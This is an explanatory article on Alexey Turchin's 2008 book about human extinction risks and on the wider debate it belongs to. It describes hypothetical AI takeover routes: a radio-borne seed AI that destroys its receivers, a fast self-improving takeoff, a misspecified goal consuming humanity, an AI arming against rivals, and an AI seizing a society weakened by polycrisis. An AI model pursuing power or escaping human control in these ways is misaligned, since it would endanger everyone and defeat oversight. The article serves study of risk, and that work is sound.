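# Alexey Turchin's "Structure of the Global Catastrophe" (2008) and its analysis of artificial intelligence

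## The book, its author and its editions

*Structure of the Global Catastrophe: Risks of Human Extinction in the XXI Century* is a book by the Russian writer Alexey Turchin about how humanity could die out before 2100. The Russian text dates from 2008. An English edition later went on sale through Lulu, a self-publishing company that prints books on demand. The book deals with many dangers, including artificial intelligence (AI), which it covers at length.

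Turchin announced the English edition on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival. He wrote that the book was intended to be a "complete up to date source book on information about existential risks", which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

While still writing the book, Turchin realized how hard it would be to make its list of risks complete. In 2008 he took it for review to a family friend, a geologist named Aranovich, as he recounts in a later post on the internet forum LessWrong, *A Map: Typology of Human Extinction Risks*. They began to talk about machines that could melt their way down through the Earth, and Aranovich mentioned that his institute had designed a cheap and fast one. Turchin thought it could become a doomsday weapon, useful for blackmailing the whole world.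 He was most surprised by how easily he had come across it. If a friend with no connection to the study of extinction knew of such a thing, and did not fully see it as a danger, then specialists in other fields might know of many more. This is a good reason to compile a long list, but also to doubt that one author could ever finish it.

### The author

Turchin was in his mid-thirties when the book appeared; the Arch Mission Foundation's profile *Alexey Turchin* gives his birth year as 1973. An early biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin* (English sources spell his first name both ways), describes him as an active member of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, which wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits. When it was written, he was attending Moscow State University, where he had studied physics and art history. He had also published a Russian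 novel, *Walk in the Forest*, about an attempt to create a world without suffering, and he made all of the Lifeboat Foundation's Russian translations, including those of several English papers on extinction.

One of his early articles, *Is SETI dangerous?*, gives an idea of his thinking about AI in those years. SETI is the search for radio signals from civilisations elsewhere in the universe. Turchin argued that if a small program can grow into a powerful one (a "seed AI"), a distant civilisation could send one by radio. The signal would begin with video, which is easy to recognise because each line and each picture ends with a regular mark. The senders would use the video to explain their language and promise great benefits to anyone who ran the code that followed. A naive civilisation would run the program and be destroyed by it.

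He presented the same idea in June 2010 at a summit of Humanity+, an international transhumanist organisation. He had not received a visa, so he stayed in Moscow and appeared by Skype video. He wrote on the blog that, ironically, his position was like that of the alien AI in his talk, except that he could also hear the other side.

Life extension became his other main subject. From 2010 he worked at the Foundation Science for Life Extension in Moscow, and he later founded Digital Immortality Now, a startup that collects data about people in the hope of one day bringing them back to life. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) lists both organizations under his name. He is a different person from Peter Turchin, the complexity scientist who founded cliodynamics, which applies complexity science to history.

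### The Russian text and the Lulu paperback

The clearest trace of the Russian publication is a catalogue entry for its foreword, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that he directed, listed the foreword among its publications as Bostrom (2008), *Parenthetical word*. The entry places it in volume 2 of a series called "Dialogues about the Future" and lists I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd where a catalogue usually puts a book's editors. A second entry, *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, which the Institute posted in December 2015, identifies them as editors of the series and Turchin as the author of the book. It also calls the work an "online book".

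The foreword's strange title is probably a mistranslation. The Russian phrase *vvodnoe slovo* ordinarily means "opening remarks", but in grammar it means a parenthetical word. Both entries list the foreword as "pp. 22", which could be a page number or a length, though a page number seems more likely for something called opening remarks.

The English paperback seems to have gone on sale in or shortly after the second half of June 2010, although the Institute's entry for the book, Turchin (2008), *Structure of the global catastrophe*, names Lulu as the publisher and 2008 as the year. Turchin's announcement that the paperback was "now available" is undated, but the blog runs from newest to oldest, and the announcement appears above a notice, posted on 18 June 2010, for a health competition opening that day. Turchin's note about his Skype appearance is further down, and the Lifeboat Foundation's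 *Archive for the ‘extinction’ tag* dates it to 12 June 2010.

The Institute's date of 2008 may be the year of the Russian text. The Institute's entries for the book and for Bostrom's foreword both link to the same paperback on Amazon (ISBN 1446141179), so whoever compiled them seems to have treated the Russian publication and the Lulu edition as the same.

Alternatively, an English text may already have been in circulation. Turchin's announcement also pointed to a free copy, under the English title, on the document-sharing site Scribd, where it is document number 6250354. A post on the same blog from 30 December 2009 links to Scribd document 24541542. If Scribd numbered its documents in the order of upload, the free copy was online well before the end of 2009 and at least several months before the paperback. On this evidence, the Russian text dates from 2008 and the Lulu paperback from 2010,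 with a free English version appearing between the two or as early as the Russian one.

Turchin also seems to have let people read the book before he had finished it. In its biography of him, the Lifeboat Foundation invites visitors to read *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* in Russian, then says in the next paragraph that he is "currently working" on it. A copy from the web may differ from the text in the series, so anyone who quotes the book should say which version they are using.

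The full text was not available, so this account is based on these catalogue entries, the Lifeboat Foundation's pages and Turchin's other writings. It therefore does not list the chapters, give a page count for the part on AI or summarise the forewords.

The book was distributed for free but did not become a standard reference in English. In July 2011 the risk researcher Seth Baum compiled a list of 115 general works on global catastrophic risk, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute later republished as Baum (2011), *Bibliography*. The list includes popular articles and unpublished drafts but not Turchin's book. Its omission is weak evidence of neglect, because Baum expected to have missed some works and asked readers to send in more.

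### Books with similar titles

Turchin also published *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 More Scenarios for the End of the World") in 2008, a popular 320-page paperback from the Moscow publisher Evropa. He and Mikhail Batin later wrote *Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe* (2012), a large-format hardcover of 263 pages. They present the century as a choice between physical immortality and catastrophe, and they want to move the reader to work for the better outcome.

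Turchin's book is most likely to be confused with *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), an English collection that Oxford University Press published in July of that year. Bostrom edited it with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, so his name is attached to both books. In the collection, 25 experts write about the dangers they know best, from natural disasters and nuclear war to nanotechnology and general AI, while Turchin covered the whole field alone.

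The two titles also use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different size. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the editors' threshold as roughly 10 million deaths (about 0.15 per cent of the world's population in 2008) or 10 trillion dollars in damage. Turchin uses "global catastrophe" to mean an event that kills everyone, as his subtitle indicates. A pandemic with 50 million dead would therefore count as a global catastrophe only in the Oxford collection's sense.

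### Extinction, existential risk and combined causes

Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* quotes a definition of existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes extinction, but also outcomes in which people survive in a drastically and permanently worse state, such as a world tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. It excludes disasters from which humanity eventually recovers, however many people they kill. Turchin's global catastrophe is therefore narrower than an existential catastrophe, and much narrower than a global catastrophe in the Oxford sense.

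In practice the borders are less clear, because a disaster that leaves survivors can make later extinction more likely. Years after the book, a reader of Turchin's LessWrong post objected that his chart mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation. Turchin replied that he wanted to show only extinction risks, but that collapse makes extinction more likely, and he proposed putting such things in a separate row as "second level risks". The same idea underlies the distinction between a single-factor scenario, in which one cause is enough to kill everyone, and a multi-factor scenario, in which several causes combine, or trigger or worsen one another.

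The machines that Turchin discussed with Aranovich can serve as an example of a single cause. An earlier proposal, Stevenson's probe, was to send scientific instruments through the mantle to the Earth's core in a drop of at least 60,000 tons of molten iron. Ćirković argued against it because the probe would leave a channel of molten debris, and the high pressure in the core could push material up through that channel. Gas would then escape from the core as in a giant volcanic eruption, change the composition of the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. This scenario requires no war or earlier disaster to weaken humanity first.

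It is much less impressive as a forecast. Turchin himself considered Stevenson's version practically impossible. Aranovich's alternative was a nuclear reactor that would melt its way down at 1,000 kilometres a month and reach the core in about three months. The institute had no money to build it and kept the details secret, so the claims about its speed and low cost rest on a private conversation.

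*Reduction of human intelligence as global risk*, a March 2010 post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, describes a scenario that combines a decline in intelligence with a regional disaster, neither of which would kill everyone by itself. According to the post, a small number of talented people make most of a society's advances, and poor education or pollution that damages the brain could reduce that number. In a population of billions, enough capable people would remain for humanity to survive. If the disaster also cut the population sharply, that reserve would be gone, and the survivors' low intelligence would make them less likely to cope with whatever came next.

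The same post applies this reasoning to the pollutants. Lead, mercury and dioxin may each stay below the level that health standards allow, while their combined effect is larger than any of the standards takes into account. The example illustrates the form of a multi-factor scenario, but the evidence for a real danger is weak. For arsenic, which the post treats as the main threat, it relies on one writer, Sergio Dani, who links the metal to Alzheimer's disease. The post also concedes at the end that average IQ is rising.

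Covering combinations of causes in a complete source book takes much more work than covering single causes. Each new danger adds only one item to a list of single causes, but it can also combine with every danger already listed. Turchin later listed about 100 extinction risks, though he did not think all of them were really dangerous. A hundred risks form 4,950 different pairs, not counting combinations of three or differences in which cause comes first.

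## How the book says AI could destroy humanity

Turchin knew the English-language arguments about AI in detail, because he had translated some of them. His Russian translations for the Lifeboat Foundation include *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom's 2002 essay on the ways humanity could end or lose its future, and a paper on AI as a factor in global risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who works on making very capable AI safe. The arguments below come mainly from these two works and Turchin's other writings, not from the book's AI chapter. They show what he could draw on, but not which arguments he adopted or how he changed them.

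Turchin's later articles probably contain some of the chapter's ideas. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that his attempts to translate the book into English "didn't work well", so he was slowly turning its content into articles. The articles may also include ideas newer than the book.

### A hostile program from space

The AI scenario most clearly Turchin's own in this period is the radio message in *Is SETI dangerous?*. He was responding to the physicist Richard Carrigan, who had asked whether signals from space might need decontaminating. Turchin thought the danger was much greater than Carrigan had supposed if a seed AI is possible.

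In the passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, Turchin calls the senders' programs "space viruses or trojans", so they are presumably meant to spread. The senders have no power on Earth until people give it to them by running the code.

Keeping the code on an isolated computer would help only if everyone who recorded the signal did so. Anyone with a good enough antenna on the right side of the Earth could record it, and one careful laboratory could not stop another from running the program.

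The argument has five premises:

1. Some civilisation has built an AI and wants to spread it.
2. A radio message can teach strangers to run a program on computers that the senders have never seen.
3. Somebody who receives the message runs the program.
4. The program is very capable, or can make itself so.
5. It can kill its hosts before they stop it.

The third is easy to believe, given the promised benefits and the number of people who might receive the signal. Nobody can check the first, since no such message has ever arrived.

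Turchin emphasized the fourth premise, but the senders may not need a seed. They could send a finished AI if the receivers had computers large enough to run it. At a million bits per second, a program of a trillion bytes would take about three months to arrive, which is no great obstacle to a patient sender. The scenario depends most on the fifth premise, because a program that people could switch off would only be a nuisance, however clever it was.

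Turchin says the latest version of the idea is a 2018 article in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, published about ten years after the book.

### From intelligence to power

An AI built on Earth would also have to gain power before people stopped it. Yudkowsky argues that it could, because its abilities might rise very quickly and great ability would bring great power.

An AI's takeoff is the period in which it rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea that this could be fast goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine, which can then design one better still.

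Yudkowsky compared this process to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When an atom in the pile splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows or dies out depending on *k*, the average number of further splits each split causes. For an AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

When *k* is close to 1, a tiny difference in it has a large effect. At 0.9994, one improvement leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, improvements before the process stops. At 1.0006, the process has no natural end, and the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. Researchers might therefore see years of modest progress and then a sharp change, without doing anything very different.

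The comparison explains well why a takeoff could come as a surprise, but it doesn't establish that one would be fast. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. 1,155 rounds would take about 19 hours if each lasted a minute, and 96 years if each lasted a month. The value of *k* could also fall as the easy improvements ran out. A sceptic can therefore accept that machines will improve themselves and still expect a takeoff slow enough for people to respond.

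Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect short rounds. Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, and computer hardware is far faster. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. An AI might also improve suddenly by gaining access to many more computers.

But thinking faster doesn't make laboratories or factories work faster. Yudkowsky answered with a scenario in which the AI works out how proteins fold, has commercial laboratories make molecules to its design, and uses them to build its own, much faster tools. He imagined this taking about a week, which at a millionfold speed-up would give the AI more than 19,000 years to think. He admitted that he was making the scenario up, and argued that a smarter mind might find a better route.

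That admission weakens the scenario as a forecast more than the general claim. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with great accuracy, so AI was capable of the first step. But AlphaFold is a specialised program that pursues no aims in the world, and predicting a natural protein's shape is much easier than designing a working factory out of proteins. The rest of the plan also needs reliable experiments, and each failed one delays it.

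A more basic objection is that intelligence does not by itself give anyone power, since professors do not rule the world and many powerful people are not especially clever. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison, because the difference in intelligence between a professor and a politician is tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. Intelligence in his sense includes persuasion, planning and invention as well as skill at exams. Humans control the fate of most other large animals despite having no great strength or sharp claws.

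I think he is right about the comparison, but it leaves out that humans gained that control in large numbers, over many thousands of years, by passing on what they had learned. One human alone in a forest is not very powerful. An AI would start with much of that knowledge in written form and might be able to run many copies of itself, so it would not have to repeat that history. It would still need people or machines to act for it. The disagreement is about how quickly it could get them, and whether anyone would notice in time.

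### Mistakes in the goals

The alien senders intend harm, whereas Yudkowsky worried mainly about an AI whose makers mean well but get its goal system wrong. An AI's goal system is whatever determines which outcomes it works towards.

Turchin starts from the premise that an AI pursues the goals it has, which may not be the ones its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, including what people need to live. A very powerful AI whose goals give no weight to people will therefore tend to destroy them as a side effect. In Bostrom's example from *Existential Risks*, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

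In this scenario, the AI follows its goal system from beginning to end, without resenting its makers or wanting to be free. Yudkowsky thought that people who imagine a rebellion are attributing human feelings to a machine that may have none.

Turchin distinguished between philosophical failure, in which the makers choose a goal that would be bad even if the AI achieved it perfectly, and technical failure, in which the AI does not work as they think it does. He illustrated technical failure with a story about a neural network that researchers trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs that the researchers had not used in training, but failed when the army tried it. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but neural networks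 do make this kind of mistake.

The army can find the fault in a tank detector and send the program back, but Yudkowsky feared a fault that would show only after the AI had become too powerful to correct. He discussed a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to value signs of human happiness, such as smiling faces. A weak AI could get more smiles only by pleasing people, so its behaviour would look good in every test. A much stronger one might fill all the space it could reach with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

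An AI this clever would probably know what its makers had meant, but it could know this without wanting the same thing. Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and he thought making one was a separate problem from making an AI intelligent.

The argument is strongest if the first very powerful AI arrives suddenly. In a slow takeoff, people would have many chances to learn from smaller failures. They might still not learn, but they would not have to get everything right on the first attempt.

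The extreme form of this scenario later dominated discussion of extinction by AI. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) begins with the complaint that debate centers on either mild harms such as unemployment or a superintelligence fixated on a random goal.

### A human who gains the same power

The superintelligence could also begin as an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer, which Bostrom considered in *Existential Risks*. An upload could run faster, use more hardware and improve its own design, and each improvement could help it find the next. If this happened suddenly, one person's mind would become far more capable than everyone else's. It could then invent new technologies and prevent anyone else from reaching the same level.

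The danger here comes from the uploaded person's character. The upload already has human values, so nobody has to specify its goals from scratch, but some human values are selfish or cruel. Other people may trust the upload at first, and by the time they have reason to worry, it may be too strong to stop.

Bostrom classed this separately from extinction, among the futures in which some advanced civilisation survives but realises only a small part of what was possible because one mind's preferences shape everything. It is a global catastrophe in Turchin's sense only if the upload, or whatever it becomes, also kills everyone else.

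### Competition without bad intent

About a decade after the book, Turchin argued that rivalry makes AI dangerous. An AI with ambitious goals has enemies who could defeat it, so it must acquire weapons to secure its position before pursuing anything else it wants. An AI with modest goals faces the same pressure, because it may lose to a rival that arms itself. Turchin concluded that the AIs that survive will behave like military ones, at least for a time, whatever their final goals.

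Turchin also thought that a military project whose AI cooperates with people would have an early advantage over a civilian one. The military project would be useful to the people who control soldiers, money and factories, so they would have a reason to protect it. A war for control of the world may require weapons powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, and people could die in the fighting even if the winner was not hostile to them.

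The weak point in the argument is the step from having rivals to having to defeat them. States often settle for deterrence, treaties or trade with their rivals. Turchin's conclusion follows only if an AI cannot trust such arrangements, perhaps because a rival might suddenly become much stronger. That fear is reasonable if takeoff is fast, but a very fast takeoff would also make a long war between AIs unlikely, since the first to take off would have no serious opponent. The argument works best for a takeoff of intermediate speed, or for the human projects that compete before takeoff begins, which may cut back on testing for fear of coming second.

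### A slow loss of control

People can also lose control without a takeoff or a war. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could replace human labour and thought bit by bit in the economy, culture and the state. They contrast this with the abrupt takeovers that writers on AI safety usually discuss. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems depend on them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason becomes weaker.

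In this scenario, companies and states adopt AI because it is useful, and those that refuse may fall behind. The process doesn't require any single AI to seek power. It is hard to say when people should stop it, since each step may bring real benefits and look harmless by itself.

The claim that intelligence leads to power matters much less here, because people hand the power over. The difficult premise is that they could not take it back once they saw what was happening. Voters and governments have changed course before, but the economy and the army still depended on people then. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a permanently powerless humanity might survive for a very long time. That would be an existential catastrophe, but a global catastrophe in Turchin's sense only if people eventually died out.

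## How separate risks combine

Even a complete list of dangers can give a poor idea of how likely extinction is, because one disaster can make another more likely or harder to survive. This is probably why the title of Turchin's book refers to a "structure". In the comment about his failed English translation, he wrote that he had tried in the book to explore how risks combine, an idea he found "crucial".

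The AI takeover scenarios in the previous section mostly don't depend on another disaster. But AI can also start other disasters, speed up the development of technologies that could cause them, or help people prevent them. The examples here come from Turchin's later comments and from other writers, not from the book.

### How one risk changes another

In the simplest interaction, one disaster triggers another. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales suggests in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that AI-enabled hacking could spread weapons developed with AI, because the knowledge needed to make them would be harder to keep secret.

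One disaster may also leave survivors too weak to cope with another, even if the first didn't cause the second. Turchin described how this might happen after civilisation collapsed, with survivors scavenging what was left instead of farming and making things. Such an economy keeps shrinking, people learn few useful skills in it, and it suits warlords who fight over the leftovers. His example was the former Soviet Union, where selling a factory for scrap could be more profitable than running it.

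Some of what remained after a collapse would be dangerous. Guns would last for decades, and the germs or radioactive contamination that caused the collapse might still be around. Turchin also worried that if 99 per cent of people died and all the dogs lived, feral dogs would eventually start hunting the survivors. But 1 per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, and they could use the remaining guns against the dogs. The former Soviet countries are also weak evidence for a permanent decline, since people there went back to making things. Still, the argument makes it plausible that recovery would be slow, which would leave more time for a second disaster.

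One technology can also speed up another. Bales assumes that AI will be used in research and development and lead to many new technologies. He worries in particular that language models could advise groups that would otherwise lack the skill to make a biological weapon. AI could raise the risk in this way without having any goals of its own. The danger grows with the number of such groups, even if none of them intends to use its weapon, because germs sometimes escape from laboratories. If each group had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak every year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 1 per cent for ten groups and about 9.5 per cent for a hundred.

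A general crisis can raise many risks at once, without any of them causing another. Turchin mentions "peak everything", the idea that all natural resources will run short at the same time. He thinks it should be combined with the Singularity, which he treats as the acceleration of everything. Together, he thinks, they create a very unstable situation. Shortages would give states reasons to fight, and new technology would give them new weapons. New technology could also partly offset the shortages by replacing scarce resources.

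### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, and that humanity would survive either one but not both. If the two events are independent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose that any war would come first and wreck laboratory security, raising the chance of a pandemic to 50 per cent. The chance of extinction becomes 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. A war could also make a pandemic less likely, for instance by stopping most travel. The table includes a case in which the chance of a pandemic falls to 2 per cent after a war.

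| Chance of a pandemic after a war | Chance of extinction | Chance of at least one disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 50% | 5% | 19% |

The last column is 81 per cent in every row because a century without disasters requires that there be no war (90 per cent) and then no pandemic (90 per cent). The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 19 per cent in all three cases, although extinction is 25 times as likely in the last as in the first.

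The overall chance of a pandemic does rise to 14 per cent in the last row, because some pandemics now follow from wars. Anyone who estimates a risk at 10 per cent should therefore say whether that figure includes cases caused by another disaster.

The calculation is different for a general crisis. Suppose that war and pandemic have no effect on each other, but that the century is equally likely to be calm or troubled. Each disaster has a 2 per cent chance in a calm century and an 18 per cent chance in a troubled one, so its overall chance is still 10 per cent. The chance of both is the average of 0.04 and 3.24 per cent, which is 1.64 per cent. If extinction required three such disasters, its chance would be about 0.29 per cent, nearly three times the figure for independent disasters. The effect of a common cause grows with the number of disasters a scenario requires.

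A multi-factor scenario is still no more likely than any of its parts. Even at 5 per cent, the war followed by the pandemic is half as likely as the war itself. Combinations matter most if humanity would survive almost any single disaster, or if there are so many dangerous combinations that their small chances add up.

### When a safeguard fails

Turchin has recommended Seth Baum's work on double catastrophes, which examines one combination of risks in detail. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) considered a plan to cool the Earth by injecting particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. The particles don't stay up for long, so people would have to keep replacing them. If people stopped, temperatures would rapidly return to about where they would have been without the particles.

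This would be so harmful that any society able to continue the injections would have a strong reason to do so. The scenario therefore begins with a war, a pandemic or some other catastrophe that leaves nobody able to continue. The injections stop, and the sudden warming hits people whom the first disaster has already weakened.

The same technology can thus prevent one catastrophe and help cause another. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Baum writes that society should use the particles only if climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than the double scenario is.

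Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a collapse while the injections are going on, and a 30 per cent chance that the sudden warming would then kill the survivors. The chance of both is 3 per cent, so the injections make extinction less likely only if climate change alone had more than a 3 per cent chance of causing it. The answer also depends on how long people need the injections. With a 0.2 per cent chance of collapse each year, the total chance is about 9.5 per cent over 50 years and 33 per cent over 200.

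Baum wants researchers to study catastrophes together because an engineer who knew all about the particles could not estimate the chance of a nuclear war, and a nuclear war expert might never have thought about the particles. He admits in his Scientific American article, *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, that each catastrophe is complicated enough on its own.

AI could become a similar safeguard. Bales accepts that using it in government and infrastructure might help a state handle emergencies better. He also warns that if closely connected systems rely on AI, one failure could bring down all of them. A country that depended on AI in this way might be safer in most years but much worse off in a year when the AI failed.

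Turchin also recommends *A Singular Chain of Events*, a 2009 article by Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor about extinction through a sequence of events. A long chain is easily broken. If five further events must follow the first, and each has an even chance of following the one before, the first event leads to the last about 3 per cent of the time. People can also intervene at every step, unless earlier steps have left them unable to.

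### AI harms that reinforce one another

Bales examines that loss of ability. In his model, a polycrisis is a set of harms that together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He argues that AI could plausibly cause one bad enough to be an existential catastrophe. To distinguish this from the usual takeover scenarios, he assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI that seeks unlimited resources.

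The harms on his list include hacking, surveillance, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. Most look much too small to threaten humanity. He illustrates the cost of cyberattacks with the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million.

He concentrates on how many of the harms reduce society's ability to deal with problems. If AI increases inequality, more people will try to join the elite and fail, and some of them will turn against it with popular support. The resulting unrest weakens the state. Repeated emergencies also use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain, where the health service had little capacity to spare at the worst times. Rich people, who have much of the power to act, may hardly notice the trouble from their private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone to agree on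 what is wrong.

Some of these effects can form a loop. Disinformation weakens society, which raises unemployment, which leaves people alienated and more open to disinformation. As in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, the outcome depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before, and nobody knows that ratio.

Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain nearly all power and keep it. People could hand most decisions to AI systems and be unable to take them back, much as in the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Or an AI could take over, which would be easier in a society already in crisis. An AI working for a powerful group might start with great power, and a divided state might not notice the danger or agree on a response. A less capable AI could therefore succeed,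 and one with less desire for power might think the attempt worth the risk.

This is the article's most useful addition to the takeover debate, because sceptics often picture an AI trying to overpower a society that works as well as today's. Bales also points out that concentrated power is easier to seize, because a single strike may be enough. Some historians use this to explain why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was spread more widely.

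Most of these outcomes would leave people alive, so they would not be global catastrophes in Turchin's sense. The closest match is the possibility, which Bales mentions only in a footnote, that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

Bales deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse. He notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms, and that a crisis might make people more wary of a takeover. Covid had both kinds of effect, since it overloaded British hospitals but also led scientists to produce vaccines in less than a year. Bales makes a good case that a polycrisis could happen, but his article can't establish whether interactions raise or lower the total risk from AI. When he finished it in February 2025, he called the hacking and biological skills of language models rudimentary.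 Those skills have improved greatly since then, which makes the separate harms more plausible but doesn't show how they would interact.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related distinction. A "decisive" catastrophe is an open takeover, for instance by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An "accumulative" one builds up through smaller, connected disruptions that erode economic and political structures until they cross a critical threshold. If there is such a threshold, a record of recovering from small shocks is less reassuring, because society might recover from every shock until one pushes it past the threshold.

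The resemblance between these works and Turchin's idea is not evidence that he influenced them. Bales cites Peter Turchin on rivalry within elites, but not Alexey Turchin. Baum left Alexey Turchin's book out of his 2011 reading list, though he may have used it later. The known connection between Alexey Turchin and the work of Baum, Tonn and MacGregor is that he recommended it years after his book.

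The idea that separate risks can combine has become common. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the history of the field into three waves. They describe the first as transhumanist and techno-utopian, and connect the third with the study of global systems. Turchin doesn't fit neatly into this history, because in 2008 he was an active transhumanist who was already interested in how risks combine.

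### How many disasters would be enough?

A Stanford article, *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, tries to quantify the danger by following 19 indicators, such as economic growth and trade, from 2025 to 2075 in five scenarios: a climate disaster, a world war, a technological boom that ends in collapse, a leak of synthetic compounds from laboratories and a runaway AI. In the AI scenario, the AI becomes unstoppable because groups of people finance it and agree with its aims. The model then combines events from different scenarios.

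In the model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, however deep it is. Several catastrophes close together around the middle of the period cause a long depression with no visible recovery in that time. If the catastrophes also make one another modestly worse, three to five are enough to put humanity on what the article calls a path towards extinction.

That description is much stronger than the model supports. The model includes no deaths, and the article makes clear that the "path" is a steep decline that need not end in extinction. Even a "high" shock is a 50 per cent change in a growth rate, and most shocks slow growth without reversing it. An economy growing by 1.5 per cent a year still roughly doubles in 50 years, though at 3 per cent it would have more than quadrupled. The interaction is also an assumption of the model, so the result isn't evidence that real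 disasters would interact in this way. The model is more useful for showing that the timing of disasters matters as well as their number.

Unlike Bales, this article does cite Alexey Turchin, but for a later work on AI scenarios that he wrote with David Denkenberger.

### Turchin's causal map

Turchin once tried to draw the whole structure on a single map, from evolution and the accumulation of human biases to the final catastrophe. He later admitted that its many tangled elements made it hard to read, and concluded that causal maps are easier to understand when they have fewer than ten elements.

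Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible arrows. Nine elements allow 72 arrows from one to another, and a hundred allow 9,900. Most would be left off a finished map, but someone has to consider each one first. Some disasters may be dangerous only when three coincide, which arrows between pairs can't show, and a hundred risks form 161,700 combinations of three. Reliable probabilities would be even harder to produce, since Turchin called even the figures for single risks on a later chart "more or less arbitrary".

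Turchin posted what was probably the same map online as *A map causal structure of a global catastrophe*. One reader complained that "such massive nests of arrows rarely accompany good positions", and asked whether Turchin would find the chart convincing if it came from someone who wanted a low-tech society like that of the Amish, with part of it replaced by boxes such as "reject technology". This is a fair objection, because an arrow looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The reader was also surprised that the map put the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, on a route to an agent becoming malicious.

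The causal map's treatment of AI shows how easily such a map can mislead. One box was the creation of a strong benevolent AI. A reader asked why no arrow led from it to the box for an agent becoming malicious, since even a very clever AI can make mistakes. Turchin agreed and replied that another of his maps included this possibility. Someone who saw only the causal map could have thought a benevolent AI was a much safer protection than Turchin believed.

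One remedy is to put less detail in the diagrams. *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps its diagrams abstract and builds them up gradually, so that readers can adapt them to particular risks. Bales's approach also reduces the number of arrows. If a hundred dangers affect one another only by weakening society's ability to respond, a map needs one arrow from each danger to that ability and one back, or 200 in all. But such a map would miss special connections, such as the one between a nuclear war and particles in the stratosphere, which people find only by studying those two dangers together.

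## The visual maps of risks and countermeasures

Most of Turchin's maps are easier to read than the causal one. They arrange risks or countermeasures in a grid instead of connecting them with arrows, and each fits on one page. By the end of October 2015, he had posted about ten maps on LessWrong, on subjects including extinction, life extension, and the possibility that our world is a simulation.

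In a comment there, he said that the maps had mostly the same content as his book but "gain more interest than plain text". He planned to open each chapter with a map and use the text to explain it. He gave no figures for the interest, but a reader can look over a one-page chart in a few minutes and notice what is missing, which is harder with a long book.

### The typology of extinction risks

In June 2015 Turchin posted a chart of about 100 ways humanity could die out. He wanted it to work like the periodic table and help predict new risks, so he sorted the entries by their basic mechanism and the historical period in which they could happen. He also graded each risk as main, possible or hypothetical.

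The periods come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to grow exponentially and become extremely powerful around the middle of the century. For example, a superintelligence with badly chosen goals should be nearer the column for 2050 than the one for 2030, because nobody can build one before the technology exists. Its position on the other axis shows the mechanism, and its grade shows how seriously Turchin took the risk.

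An entry's place therefore depends on the model of the future as well as on the danger itself. *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, which explains another of Turchin's maps, discusses some alternative models. Economic forecasters usually assume slow, linear growth, which he thought worked well for five to ten years ahead. In the Club of Rome's model, production and population fall sharply mid-century, and superintelligence might never appear. Turchin also thought Kurzweil was too optimistic and ignored global risks.

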